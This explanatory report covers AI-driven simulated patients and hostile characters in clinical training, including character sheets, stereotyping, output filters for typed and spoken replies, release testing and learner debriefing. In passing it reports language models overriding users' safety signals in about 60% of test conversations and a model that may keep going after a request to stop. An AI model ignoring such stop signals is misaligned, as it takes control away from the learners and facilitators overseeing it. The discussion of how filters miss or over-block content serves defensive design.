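All the students given the severe case recognized it, but only 48% got the mild case right and 41% the moderate one. The moderate figure is low partly because of a mistake in the script rather than the model's performance. Three other experts read the script, and all of them found two symptoms that its writers had not meant to include, which made the depression severe. By that standard, 59% of the students were right. A second group of experts could have caught the mistake before any student met the simulated patient.

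#### What happened with suicidality

The script placed each patient at one of four stages: a passive wish to die, suicidal thoughts, plans or preparations, or suicidal actions. Students identified the right stage 67% of the time. The chatbot sometimes avoided questions about suicide, but it never denied suicidal thoughts that the script included. Real patients can be evasive too, so such avoidance is defensible in an advanced exercise. Holderried and colleagues suggest clearer warning signs for beginners.

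The students' own reluctance to discuss suicide was a larger problem. In the 23 conversations the experts examined, five students never raised the subject and nine did not explore it enough, although their teachers had told them to. An evasive patient makes it easier for such a student to avoid the subject. An author could have the patient give a second, plainer hint if the student has not asked about suicide by the middle of the conversation.

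### How characters reproduce stereotypes

A model fills gaps in a character sheet with what its training data makes likely, and this can turn an ordinary patient into a stereotype. *Almost Clinical* (2026) reports a test in which two models wrote stories about patients who differed only in ethnicity. Llama mentioned marijuana 25 times in stories about White British patients and 1,189 times in two versions of the stories about Afro-Caribbean patients. Even if the second figure covers twice as many stories, the rate is nearly 24 times as high. Mistral's figures were 26 and 77, a much smaller difference, so the choice of model matters.

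These were written records, but a live simulated patient asked about drugs could draw on the same associations. A student who met many such patients might start to expect drug use from Afro-Caribbean people. The simplest remedy is to state the patient's drug use on the sheet, even if it is "none". Authors can also change only the ethnicity on the sheet and compare the answers.

People who write hostile characters have their own stereotypes. *Simulation for Teaching on Racial Microaggressions and Bystander Intervention* advises against always casting the same kind of person as the aggressor, such as an elderly white patient. This pattern is hard to notice in a single scenario, so somebody should check the whole library for it.

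#### What PatientAct does about it

PatientAct gives each client a history that explains their problem, to make them an individual. The profile records what made the person vulnerable, what set off the current episode, what keeps it going and their strengths. One example client learned to hide her feelings after her parents separated, and now withdraws whenever somebody seems to dismiss her. A history like this is harder to reduce to "a depressed person" than a list of symptoms is. Annotators rated the variety among profiles 4.2 out of 5.

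Sabour and colleagues concede that a language model still wrote the profiles, which may therefore reflect its biases, including neglect of how people outside Western countries express mental illness. They drew ages, ethnicities and jobs from US statistics, which varies the clients' demographics but not how culture shapes their distress. Their tests covered only depression and anxiety, in English, and did not measure whether counsellors learned more.

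#### What the self-stigma simulator does

Some people with mental illness come to believe other people's prejudices about it, which psychologists call self-stigma. Students can't recognize these beliefs unless the character expresses them, but a character who expresses them constantly becomes a caricature.

Lan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SSR*, trained two small open models to write a simulated patient's private monologue before each reply. In four steps, the patient is aware of a stereotype (depressed people are weak), suspects that it is true, applies it to themselves and feels worse. The patient may then say only "I've been feeling down." The training data also included conversations without self-stigma, so that the models would learn when not to express it.

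Self-blame made up 64% of the self-stigma that earlier simulators expressed. In the new models, this share fell to between 50% and 55%, and avoidance became more common. Three raters with graduate training in mental health also found the new models slightly more authentic. In conversations likely to trigger self-stigma, the new models scored 6.71 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.44 for the best earlier simulator.

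The new patients were still too mild. The raters' stigma score rose by 1.33 points from neutral to triggering conversations, compared with 2.93 in the original dialogues. An earlier simulator also got a higher overall quality rating than the new one in the triggering conversations.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate or biased portrayal could reinforce stereotypes and mislead trainees, and that their source dialogues may contain social biases. They used GPT-5 both to label self-stigma in the training data and to judge the results, so the same errors could have gone unnoticed at both stages. They do not consider the system ready for clinical use. A developer who copies the method must also hide the monologue from the learner, because its prejudices are blunter than anything the patient says.

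### A character sheet for a hostile relative

The following sheet is for a hypothetical course in which nurses practise talking to angry families. The software tracks the level and gives the model only the entries needed for the next reply.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Learning aim | The nurse acknowledges the anger, gives accurate information and sets a limit on insults. |
| Person | Martin Kerr, 47, a delivery driver. His mother, Joan, fell this morning and has waited nine hours in the emergency department. |
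| Goal | He wants a definite time when a doctor will see her. He believes that the staff have forgotten her. |
| Facts | Joan had an X-ray six hours ago. Nobody has told Martin the result. He has not been drinking and has no weapon. |
| Guarded fact | Joan phoned him before she fell, and he didn't answer. The software releases this only at level 1. |
| Level 1 | Tired and sarcastic. "Nine hours. Is that normal here?" |
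| Level 2 (start) | Interrupts and blames the nurse. "You've walked past her four times. Do you even know her name?" |
| Level 3 (maximum) | Shouts and insults the nurse's competence. "You're useless. Get me somebody who can do the job." |
| Down one level | The nurse acknowledges the wait and gives a concrete next step. |
| Up one level | The nurse tells him to calm down, blames him or ignores the same question twice. |
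| Limits | No slurs, sexual remarks or threats of violence. No comments on the nurse's body, accent, ethnicity, religion or family. No medical advice. |
| End | The nurse presses stop, sets a clear limit and calls a colleague, or has spent three turns at level 3. |

If the nurse says, "Nine hours is a long time, and I'm sorry. The doctor will bring the X-ray result at six," Martin drops to level 1. The software then adds the missed phone call to the model's instructions, and Martin may mention it if the nurse asks gently. If the nurse says, "Sir, you need to calm down," he goes up to level 3 and the phone call stays out of the instructions.

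Models tend to play hostile people as merely loud, so Martin has a goal and a reason for his anger. The sample lines show the model how far to go at each level, which an instruction like "be quite rude" would not. Holderried and colleagues similarly found that detailed sample answers worked better than general instructions. The sheet specifies that Martin hasn't been drinking so that the model won't invent drunkenness to explain his behaviour.

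The limits ban personal remarks because the software has no information about who the nurse is, and an insult about an accent would hurt some learners far more than others. A lesson on racist relatives would need its own sheet, with the remarks written out. The model's output may still break a limit, so a separate check has to block any forbidden line before the nurse hears it.

Martin cannot prepare a nurse for violence, because staff have to practise where to stand and when to leave, and they need a room and an actor to do that.

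## Filtering and testing what a character says

Martin Kerr's character sheet allows him to call the nurse useless but forbids remarks about her accent. Suppose the language model, playing him at his angriest level, writes, "Mum could die in that corridor, you're bloody useless, and can you even speak English?" The complaint about the corridor is fair and the insult is necessary for the lesson, but the question about English breaks the sheet's limits. A good check would remove the question and leave the rest.

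### Four checks on one reply

#### The model's own refusals

Safety training may stop the model from writing the line. This takes no extra work and prevents some of the worst material, but it applies the model developer's standard for acceptable speech rather than the course's. Martin may apologize or become reasonable for no reason, and the nurse then loses the chance to practice responding to his anger. The log doesn't mark softened replies, so the author may not notice that Martin has stopped being angry.

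#### A word list

A word-list filter blocks any reply that contains a forbidden expression. It is fast, and anyone can read the list to see what it will block. It would stop a slur but miss "can you even speak English?", which contains only inoffensive words. If the list includes "bloody" or "die", the filter will block the two parts of Martin's reply that belong in the lesson. Each scenario therefore needs its own list. A course on racist patients might allow the one slur that its author chose and block all others.

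#### A second model as judge

A second language model can classify a reply by its meaning. ElevenLabs' *Guardrails* describes how a customer writes a rule in ordinary language and a small model checks each reply against it, then returns "block" or "allow". For Martin, the rule could forbid comments on the nurse's accent, ethnicity, religion, body or family but allow insults about her competence.

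General-purpose filters don't make such distinctions. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default setting screens prompts and replies for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, with the threshold set at medium severity. A crisis-line simulator could hardly avoid those subjects.

*The Average Patient* (2026) reports wrongful blocking in interviews where language models played depressed patients. One question asked about thoughts of death or self-harm. When Llama 3.3 played the patient and was given only the severity of the depression, a cloud platform's self-harm filter removed the answer to that question in 78.8% of interviews. In a direct test on denials, the filter blocked all four that repeated the question's wording and passed all four that didn't name the subject. When the filter blocks a clear denial, the patient falls silent, and a student could easily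 mistake the silence for evasion.

The other six patient models lost no answers, so a supplier that tests one model and installs another could miss the problem. Prompt filters can also stop a conversation before the character speaks. On an eating-disorder questionnaire, the platform blocked 53 to 58 of 450 prompts for each OpenAI model.

An output filter can't catch what a character should have said but didn't. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that sometimes failed to ask the questions that would uncover a hidden crisis. A simulated caller can fail similarly by never giving the warning sign that the lesson depends on.

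#### A human reviewer

A reviewer with the character sheet can tell whether the author intended an insult. They can also notice that Martin has become too mild, or that every aggressive relative in the library has the same accent. A reviewer who sees only the flagged line may object to everything Martin says at level 3.

Human review normally happens after the session, when the nurse has already heard the remark. It is also separate from looking for customers who misuse characters.

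### StsPatient's severity control

The method that makes a character realistic sometimes also makes it abusive. *Beyond Prompt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes StsPatient, which simulates people with cognitive impairment so that nurses and therapists can practise talking to them. Each simulated patient has a deficit in memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning or social cognition (the ability to understand other people and respond appropriately).

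Most simulators describe a deficit on the character sheet, but StsPatient changes the model's internal activity as it writes. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which it revises layer by layer before it produces each token (a word or part of a word). StsPatient changes them in three steps:

1. GPT-5 writes 1,000 pairs of examples for each deficit. Asked about breakfast, for instance, a healthy patient remembers oatmeal and coffee, while an impaired one wonders whether the toast was yesterday. Other pairs contrast instructions to act healthy or impaired.
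2. Software compares the hidden states that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, produces for the two halves of each pair. It averages the differences to get a steering vector, which points from healthy speech towards impaired speech.
3. While the model writes a reply, the software adds the vector to the hidden state at some tokens, chosen at random.

The new hidden state is h′ = h + zαv, where h is the old state, v is the steering vector and α is a fixed strength. The variable z is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise, where s is the severity setting. At s = 0.3, the software pushes about 30 of every 100 tokens towards impairment.

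Earlier methods varied the strength α, which is hard to control because too low a value changes nothing and too high a value makes the model produce gibberish. Varying the probability works better. Human judges put three StsPatient dialogues in the right order of severity 92% of the time, compared with 80% for a method that varied the strength. The probability is not a clinical score, so a setting of 0.5 doesn't correspond to moderate dementia.

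#### Abuse at high severity

To show the effect of the setting on social cognition, Zhang and colleagues had a therapist ask, "You're not turning into a hermit, are you?"

| Severity | What the patient replied |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Admitted pulling away from people and wanted to change |
| 0.5 | Took "hermit" literally and asked why the therapist cared |
| 0.6 | Felt that everyone else was better off without them |
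| 0.8 | Swore mildly and didn't want to see the therapist's face |
| 1.0 | Called the therapist's face stupid and questioned the point of breathing |

These are single replies, so they illustrate the trend but don't give a rate. In the examples for the other four deficits, high settings produced confusion, not abuse.

Some of the hostility seems to come from the social-cognition vector itself. When the researchers amplified that vector and asked the model a neutral question about what a meaningless symbol represented, it swore and refused to answer.

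#### What the filters caught

In sessions with human participants, a word list replaced harmful expressions with a neutral placeholder and flagged them for review. Zhang and colleagues later checked their logs and found no flagged replies below a severity of 0.8. But a word list can flag only the expressions on it. The patient at 0.6 used no offensive words but expressed a feeling that others are better off without them, which is a recognized warning sign of suicide. If the case's author hadn't planned this, a student might spend the rest of the session on a risk outside the lesson.

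The researchers also applied an additional language-model filter to every sample above 0.5 from their severity experiments. They report that it caught every instance of harmful content, but they don't report how many replies they checked, how many of those were harmful, or how many harmless ones the filter blocked.

A perfect result is stronger evidence that the filter works if the test included many harmful replies. If there were only ten, a filter that normally misses a quarter of harmful replies would still have had a 6% chance of catching them all. If there were 100, a perfect result would make a miss rate above 3% unlikely. A filter that blocked every reply, including harmless ones, would also catch all the harmful ones.

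Zhang and colleagues recommend combining the model filter with conservative severity settings, and they warn that their result may not apply to other prompts or models. The recommendation is sensible, but it can exclude severely impaired patients whom some staff need practice with. They defined severe impairment as 0.7 to 0.9, so a limit just below 0.8 removes about half of that range.

### When the character is already speaking

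A filter can check a typed reply before the learner sees it, but a spoken reply often starts before the model has finished generating it, so the learner may hear a sentence before any filter has checked it. McDowell points out that users of live video characters have already experienced a problem by the time the system detects it. He concludes that safety systems need to predict problems as well as react to them.

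#### Delaying speech

The safest method is to hold the whole reply until the checks finish. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes this as the default in its filtering toolkit. In ElevenLabs' version, the checks typically add 200 to 500 milliseconds. This delay is noticeable in a fast spoken conversation but would matter much less for the video agents in Barrington's study, which were already slow to reply.

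Delaying a reply also allows time to replace it. ElevenLabs can discard a blocked reply and have the model write up to three replacements before ending the call. The default retry instruction is for the character to apologize and say that it can't answer, which would be absurd from Martin. A simulator developer should replace that instruction with something like "stay angry, but don't mention the nurse's accent". ElevenLabs warns that delays and retries can behave unpredictably with voice, and recommends delaying replies mainly in text conversations.

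#### Checking speech in pieces

Software can also check and release a reply one piece at a time. By default, Amazon's cloud service scans each chunk before sending it on, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) check a reply one sentence at a time. While their filter checks one sentence, the main model is already writing the next, so the user notices little delay after the start.

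Across five sets of test conversations, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies. If a character gives 20 safe replies in a session and the filter's mistakes are independent, the filter would wrongly interrupt about 79% of sessions at least once (1 − 0.9259²⁰). The test conversations were mostly with chatbots acting as assistants, so a character playing an angry relative would probably set off more false alarms unless the developer trained the filter on similar characters.

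Any filter that checks a reply before it is complete can also misclassify it. *FreoStream* (2026) explains that such filters block too much sensitive but harmless content and miss some attacks because they don't have the rest of the reply. Suppose Martin says, "I want to die. That's what Mum told me this morning." A filter that checks only the first sentence will wrongly classify Martin as suicidal.

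#### Stopping midway

ElevenLabs recommends that voice characters start speaking immediately and stop if a check fails. The listener may hear a small part of the blocked reply, often less than 500 milliseconds. At 150 words a minute, half a second is about one word, so the listener could still hear a slur.

OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes a similar system that checks the transcript every 100 characters, or roughly every seven seconds of speech. The model usually produces text faster than it can speak, so the check often finishes before the listener hears the harmful part. The opening words have the least protection because the character may say them before the first check runs. A transcript also doesn't record tone, so a harmless sentence spoken in a menacing voice would pass.

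Once a character has started speaking, ElevenLabs can only end the call, and it doesn't tell the user which rule the character broke. A volunteer practising with a suicidal caller could find the sudden silence more frightening than the sentence the filter stopped. The simulator should immediately show a message explaining that software ended the call and that the caller was fictional.

#### Checking the picture

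Live video needs its own check, because generated video can be harmful even when the request is not. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) reports harm in 23.8% of videos made from plainly benign requests in risky subject areas, against 2.7% in a control group of ordinary footage. In one test with no check, about 11 harmful frames got through, compared with about seven when software chose which chunks of video to examine and between one and two when a video model examined every chunk. These were general videos, so the rates may be very different for a talking face.

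It may be better for an author to record and approve a scenario's most distressing lines in advance than for a model to generate them live. The developers of the child-interview simulator did this with all of its answers. The model can still generate the less risky parts of the conversation.

### A test plan before release

Before testing begins, the team should write down what counts as a harmful incident and what counts as a wrongful block, and then count both. Otherwise a filter could get a perfect score by letting the character say almost nothing. For Martin, the plan might include:

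- Normal sessions: nurses follow the lesson, some well and some badly. These sessions are the best way to find wrongful blocks.
- Provocation: testers insult Martin, flirt with him, dare him to say something racist and try to talk him into another role. Some also ask him sincerely to stop. McDowell notes that users may abuse avatars as well as try to get harmful content out of them.
- Long sessions: testers keep talking well past the planned end, because characters are more likely to drift from their instructions in long conversations. OpenAI's live voice service allows up to 60 minutes.
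- Several languages: native speakers test each language that learners may use, and switch languages in mid-conversation. An English word list won't recognize a Polish slur, and an insult that is mild in one language may be much worse in another.
- Updates: the team repeats the tests whenever the supplier changes the model, the voice or the filter. It also repeats them after editing the character sheet.

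Reviewers should read a random sample of unflagged replies as well as the flagged ones. If they read only the flagged replies, as in StsPatient's log check, they won't find out what the filter missed.

An update can spoil a lesson without adding anything offensive for a filter to catch. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer reports that callers began to hear long silences after an upgrade to a newer OpenAI voice model. The silences stopped when the developer went back to the old model with identical prompts. This is one person's experience, but in a suicide-prevention exercise, a 20-second silence could change how a volunteer understands the caller.

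#### What 300 clean sessions rule out

A team that tests 300 independent sessions may find no harmful output even if the system sometimes produces it. If the true rate of harmful sessions is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a true rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

At the usual 95% confidence level, the team can rule out incident rates above about 1%, but not lower rates. At 1%, a hospital that runs 5,000 sessions should expect about 50 incidents. The true number may be much smaller, or even zero, but the tests don't establish that.

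A convenient approximation is that n clean sessions rule out rates above 3/n. The same test can therefore support very different claims:

| Test result | Highest rate still plausible | Incidents in 5,000 sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None in 60 sessions | About 5% | About 250 |
| None in 300 sessions | About 1% | About 50 |
| One in 300 sessions | About 1.6% | About 80 |
| None in 3,000 sessions | About 0.1% | About 5 |

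If a team divides 300 sessions equally among five languages, the row for 60 sessions applies to each language, even if the overall result looks good. Updating the model also reduces the number of relevant sessions, because sessions with the old model provide little evidence about the new one.

The calculation also assumes that the test sessions are independent and resemble real ones. Ten testers who each repeat the same script 30 times provide much less information than 300 different nurses. Language models could play the nurses cheaply, but they may behave too much alike. *The Average Patient* found that simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same total symptom scores. If simulated nurses are just as uniform, thousands of sessions could miss the unusual remark that provokes Martin.

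### The USC expert consensus

*Ensuring Safety, Ethics, and Efficacy* (Rizzo and Mozgai, 2025) summarizes an expert panel's broader advice on chatbots and virtual humans in health care, including those that support clinical training. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies organized the panel. The advice covers how agents present themselves and engage users, privacy and safety, user experience, improvement over time, and data from outside sources such as wearable sensors.

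The essay attributes these practices to "ethical reasoning, technical feasibility, and clinical sensibility". It doesn't cite a study for each recommendation or grade the evidence. Agreement among experts is a reasonable basis for action, but it isn't evidence that a measure works. Other research supports some of the recommendations better than others:

| Recommendation | Evidence that bears on it |
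|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Good evidence of the need, since people often take models for humans in typed conversation |
| Let users pause or leave | Some. Two open models overrode players' safety signals in about 60% of test conversations, which favours a control outside the model |
| Keep trained professionals involved | Some for scoring, since MedSimAI matched the human score exactly only about a third of the time |
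| Audit the system over time | Some. Models differ greatly in how often they admit to being an AI, so a change of model can matter |
| Detect signs of crisis and bring in a person | Weak for automatic detection. The blocked denials in *The Average Patient* show that a filter can mistake "no" for a warning sign |
| Get explicit consent before using data from wearable sensors | Mainly an ethical and legal argument, which doesn't need a trial |

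None of this evidence comes from a trial in which some learners used a simulator that followed the recommendations and others used one that didn't.

Some of the advice also needs adapting for a character. Rizzo and Mozgai want systems to draw on peer-reviewed sources and admit uncertainty, but a simulated patient may need to be confidently wrong about their own illness. They also favour systems that retain no data where feasible, which makes auditing harder. A training provider could keep its test sessions and a record of each time the filter blocks something, and delete recordings of learners sooner.

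Crisis detection is the hardest recommendation to apply to suicide-prevention training. The character will talk about suicide in nearly every session, so the detector should check only what the learner says. But a good learner will ask about suicide too, so someone has to read the conversation to tell whether the learner is doing the exercise or asking for help.

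## Preparing, protecting and debriefing learners

A simulated caller can leave a volunteer shaken even if it passes every filter and says exactly what the scenario's writer intended. Protecting that volunteer depends mainly on what people do before, during and after the call. Most research on this comes from nursing and medical simulations with manikins or actors, so applying it to AI characters involves some guesswork.

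### Telling useful stress from harm

*Psychological Harm in High‐Fidelity Simulation* (El Hussein and Sheehan, 2026) examines 39 publications on emotional reactions to realistic nursing simulations. It defines psychological harm as intense or sustained emotional disruption that exceeds the expected stress of learning and impairs a learner's ability to engage, reflect or feel safe. In this account, harm also involves a lack of psychological safety and distress that continues after the simulation.

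Two of their invented students illustrate how they define harm. Learner A leads the resuscitation of a simulated infant after a hurried prebrief. The infant dies without warning, and the facilitator opens the debrief with a list of errors. Weeks later, the student is still ashamed, avoids simulations and feels anxious around infants. Learner B freezes during a breathing emergency, gets a similarly cold debrief and broods about it for days. Then an instructor checks in and explains that freezing is common early on, and the student goes back with renewed confidence. By this definition, only Learner A has suffered harm, because Learner B's distress did not last.

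Four conditions tend to precede harm to learners: emotionally or ethically intense content, too little preparation, unskilled or humiliating facilitation, and a setting that puts performance first. Learners who are harmed may lose confidence, avoid simulations and apply less of what they learned to clinical work. El Hussein and Sheehan attribute the harm more to facilitators than to scenarios. They also warn that describing ordinary stress as harm could discourage teachers from setting demanding exercises.

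Their definition of harm requires a lack of psychological safety, so it excludes a volunteer whom everybody treated kindly but who has nightmares for a month after a suicide call. Anyone running a simulator would do better to count all excessive, lasting distress as harm and to treat a lack of safety as one possible cause.

#### How safe a simulation should feel

*The benefits and boundaries of psychological safety in simulation-based education* (Madsgaard and Svellingen, 2025) reviewed 13 studies, mostly of nursing students. All 13 recommended psychological safety because students found simulation stressful. Students disliked being watched or filmed, not knowing what would happen, and making mistakes in front of others. Four also argued that safety lets teachers set harder tasks, because students who feel safe will risk failing.

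One study in the review aimed to avoid any uncomfortable feelings in simulations, but students in another said they wanted some healthy anxiety and a challenge beyond their comfort zone. Madsgaard and Svellingen argue that too much comfort leads to complacency and prepares students poorly for practice. Their argument is plausible but comes mainly from educational theory, and none of the 13 studies compared a comfortable simulation with a demanding one.

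Teachers are not very good at judging how students feel. In a survey included in the same review, covering 101 students and 24 teachers, students reported more anxiety than the teachers had expected. Facilitators in other studies said that anxious students often kept their fears to themselves, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a course is going well.

### Before the session

#### Screening without asking for a history

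A tutor who asks volunteers whether they have lost somebody to suicide forces them to either disclose it or lie. A general question about trauma could flag most of a class without showing who would struggle with this particular caller. West and Johnson (2026), in *Applying Trauma‐Informed Principles to Support Learner Engagement and Wellbeing*, cite research suggesting that up to 85% of people have encountered a traumatic event by university age.

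West and Johnson ran workshops with 38 medical educators from six UK medical schools. They assumed that anyone in the room may have experienced trauma, and did not ask about it. A course can do the same by describing the scenario to everyone a week ahead and letting each learner accept it, choose a different one or ask for a private conversation. Learners should not have to give a reason, and their replies should go only to one named person.

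El Hussein and Sheehan prefer an open discussion during the prebrief to a formal questionnaire. This may suit a facilitator who knows the group well, but few people will want to mention a brother's suicide in front of classmates, so learners still need a private way to disclose such things. Private disclosure will miss some people too. One educator in West and Johnson's workshops pointed out that students may say they are fine and then find that "something bubbles up".

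#### The prebrief

Nova Scotia Health divides the prebrief into preparation, when learners get materials about the content and aims, and briefing, when they hear about roles, expectations and the schedule. Dong, Altshuler and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety in health professions education*, recommend adding ground rules, a statement on confidentiality and an explicit assumption that everyone means to do their best. When a character is AI-driven, the facilitator should also explain how extreme its behaviour may become, who can read the conversation, and whether anyone will grade it.

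The best evidence for a particular kind of prebrief comes from a study of 281 nursing students that Madsgaard and Svellingen reviewed. Teams whose members drew concept maps of the patient's care beforehand felt safer and performed resuscitation better than teams that prepared without the maps. This supports giving learners something useful to do before the simulation, but it is little evidence about the value of reassuring speeches. TTUHSC (2025), a Texas university health sciences centre, similarly warns teachers that the phrases in its prebrief script will not "magically establish psychological safety", and that this safety depends largely on how they question learners over time.

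Persico, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of the Healthcare Simulation Standards of Best Practice Prebriefing*, note that relatively little is known about how prebriefing affects a simulation's success. Practice varies accordingly. Hoang, Copnell and colleagues (2025), in *End‐Of‐Life Simulation in Undergraduate Nursing Curricula*, surveyed nursing schools in Australia and New Zealand and found that prebriefs for simulated end-of-life care lasted from one to 50 minutes.

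#### What content notices do

Many teachers hope that a warning will soften the effect of distressing material. Experiments have mostly found that it doesn't. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings*, pooled the available studies, and APS's *Caution*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, gives the results:

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning |
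|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before the material | 5 | Higher |
| Distress, fear or anxiety after it | 9 | No difference |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | No difference overall |
| Understanding written material | 3 | No difference |

Bridgland and colleagues describe the findings on avoidance as mixed, because in some circumstances a warning made people more likely to look. In a later study, researchers asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a week-long diary of the warnings they saw on social media. According to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), nearly 90% of those who saw a warning looked anyway, mostly out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were no more likely than others to avoid the content.

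A course therefore can't assume that the learners at greatest risk will read a notice and excuse themselves. But deciding whether to look at a post after a warning differs from deciding whether to ask a tutor for another scenario, and the scoping review *Trigger warnings in medical student education* found little evidence from medical teaching. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024) found that German students supported warnings, but that their beliefs about the effects did not match the evidence very well.

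A notice is worth giving because it lets people decide whether to take part, so it has to be specific. "Contains sensitive themes" gives a volunteer almost no information. A better notice would be: "The caller wants to die and has a plan. The call lasts up to 15 minutes, and nobody dies during it. You can stop at any time or choose another caller."

Bridgland still uses warnings in her own classes, but she tells students the warnings won't change how they react and encourages them to take steps to manage their feelings. A notice could suggest that learners avoid booking the session just before a night shift and arrange to talk to somebody afterwards. Some of the educators in West and Johnson's study would use fewer warnings as students progress, because students won't get warnings on hospital wards.

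#### A real alternative

El Hussein and Sheehan list the chance to opt out without penalty among the factors that protect learners. A learner who is sent to wait in the corridor is still penalised in practice, because they miss the lesson and everyone can see that they left.

A real alternative has the same learning aim, takes about as long and counts equally towards the course. If the aim is to practise asking an evasive caller direct questions, the simulated caller could be a man hiding the loss of his job. If several scenarios run at once on separate screens, classmates need not know who chose which.

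Offering an alternative works less well when the difficult subject is central to the job. A crisis line can't promise a volunteer that no caller will mention suicide, so an alternative mostly postpones the subject. The volunteer might begin with a milder caller and a supervisor alongside, and later discuss whether the role suits them. Some educators in the UK workshops similarly wanted to help students "sit with" their triggers, so that they had other ways to cope than leaving the room.

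### A stop control that people will use

Dong and colleagues recommend that everyone in a simulation, including the actors, be able to call a time-out. With an AI character, both the learner and the facilitator need this control. The software has to pause the simulation itself instead of relying on the model, which may continue after a request to stop.

Learners who fear looking weak may carry on rather than press the button, especially with classmates watching. The facilitator can make stopping more ordinary by having everyone press the button once during the prebrief. Offering both a pause, which briefly freezes the call, and a stop, which ends it, also helps. Neither should lower a learner's score or require an explanation.

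After a stop, the message telling the learner that the caller was fictional should also name someone they can contact immediately. If the facilitator is in the room, they should go to the learner without waiting for the others to finish.

### Debriefing and following up

The debrief often starts with what the learner did wrong, as it did for Learner A. *Does the unexpected death of the manikin* (Weiss, Jaffrelot and colleagues, 2017), a French trial with medical students, used a better order. In debriefs of at least 30 minutes, students first talked about their emotions, then analysed what they and their colleagues had done, and finally went over the key points of the treatment. The instructor also told them that the simulated patient's death had been unavoidable and was not their fault.

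The students' confidence in handling a sudden death rose significantly between the end of the scenario and the end of the debrief. Because every student had a debrief, the rise may have come from the debrief, the passing of time, or answering the same questionnaire twice. It is still reasonable to discuss emotions first, because a learner who feels ashamed will probably not take in much about technique, but nobody should have to describe their feelings to the group.

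Even a good debrief may not be enough. As one of West and Johnson's educators put it, "Just because you've done a debrief doesn't mean you've dealt with it." Distress can appear later, when the learner is at home. All 11 end-of-life programmes in Hoang's survey offered students counselling during the debrief, but only one put wellbeing contacts in the instructor's guide. Facilitators need these contacts, as well as a policy, to help a distressed student.

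*Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* gives some idea of when to check on people. In this experiment, 123 undergraduates read a passage about physical and sexual assault. Their distress was highest immediately afterwards and lower two and 14 days later. Students who met the criteria for a provisional PTSD diagnosis were more distressed at all three points, probably because of their existing symptoms. Reading is milder than talking to a suicidal character, but the results suggest that most reactions fade quickly and that a minority of people need more attention.

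A course could copy those intervals and message learners privately after two days and again after two weeks to ask whether they are sleeping badly, keep thinking about the caller or have been putting off further practice. Anyone who reports one of these problems should get a phone call from a person rather than a link to a leaflet. The software can also report that a learner has stopped booking sessions, which may be a sign of avoidance or just a busy month.

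### When a simulated patient dies without warning

A detailed notice spoils scenarios that depend on surprise. The most disputed example is the unannounced death of a simulated patient. Hoang and colleagues received usable replies from 25 nursing schools, 11 of which simulated end-of-life care. The simulated patient died in six of those programmes, and only two told students beforehand.

#### The case for telling students

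Hoang and colleagues argue that facilitators need to tell undergraduates beforehand that the simulated patient will die, because preparation helps them feel safe with a sensitive subject. El Hussein and Sheehan count deception, or a lack of informed consent to an intense scenario, among the contributors to harm. For example, a student who expected to practise giving morphine has not consented to a scenario in which the patient dies.

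Students may also blame themselves. *Impact of Unexpected Death in a Simulation Scenario on Skill Retention* (Khanduja, Bould and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which participants responded to a manikin's death mainly by looking for what they had done wrong.

#### The case for keeping quiet

Patients do die unexpectedly, and staff have to recognize what is happening. Weiss and colleagues point out that students who know a patient may die will watch for the signs more closely than they would on a ward, so the exercise no longer tests whether they would have noticed them. Hoang and colleagues summarize a related argument by Alinier and Oriot (2022), in *Simulation-based education*, that hiding part of a scenario can make it more authentic, depending on the learners' experience and the aim of the lesson.

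#### What the trials found

Weiss and colleagues randomly assigned 56 medical students to two groups, and warned the 27 students in one group that the manikin might die. The other 29 received no warning. The manikin died in both groups. After the debrief, the unwarned students scored 37.8 for confidence in handling a sudden death and the warned students scored 35.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

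The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval for that difference of about −3 to 7 points, so leaving out the warning might have lowered students' confidence slightly or raised it by a fair amount. More importantly, the trial did not measure distress or follow the students up. It gives some support to teachers who don't warn students, but it does not show that leaving out the warning is harmless.

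Other trials compared the death of a simulated patient with survival. Khanduja and colleagues had resident doctors at two Canadian universities manage a simulated cardiac arrest in which the patient either died or survived, whatever the doctors did. Three months later, 46 of them managed a similar case. Both groups averaged 29.4 on a crisis-management scale from 6 to 42, so the death had not noticeably helped or hurt their skills.

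On an anxiety scale from 20 to 80, doctors scored 7.4 points higher after the simulated patient died than after the patient survived (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 10.9). The gap was still 3.7 points after the debrief (0.1 to 7.3), though the instructors had not specifically discussed the death. Most of these doctors worked in acute care and had seen real emergencies, so students might well react more strongly.

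Earlier trials had mixed results. Khanduja and colleagues describe one in which medical students learned less after a simulated death and a very small one that found no effect. *Effect of simulated patient death on emergency worker's anxiety* reports a trial in which training reduced anxiety among emergency department staff, and the simulated death did not make the result worse by more than the margin the researchers had chosen in advance.

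#### A compromise

A course can tell everyone at the start that some of its simulated patients may die, without saying which ones or when. This preserves most of the surprise and lets learners ask for another scenario. Weiss's warned group got a more pointed notice because it came just before the case. I expect experienced emergency staff to need only the general notice, but instructors should tell beginners about the particular death, especially if the lesson is about caring for a dying patient.

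Unexplained deaths in a simulation are hard to justify when they serve no learning aim. The doctors in Khanduja's study became more anxious and showed no measurable benefit. Weiss and colleagues followed published advice against making the death result from a student's mistake.

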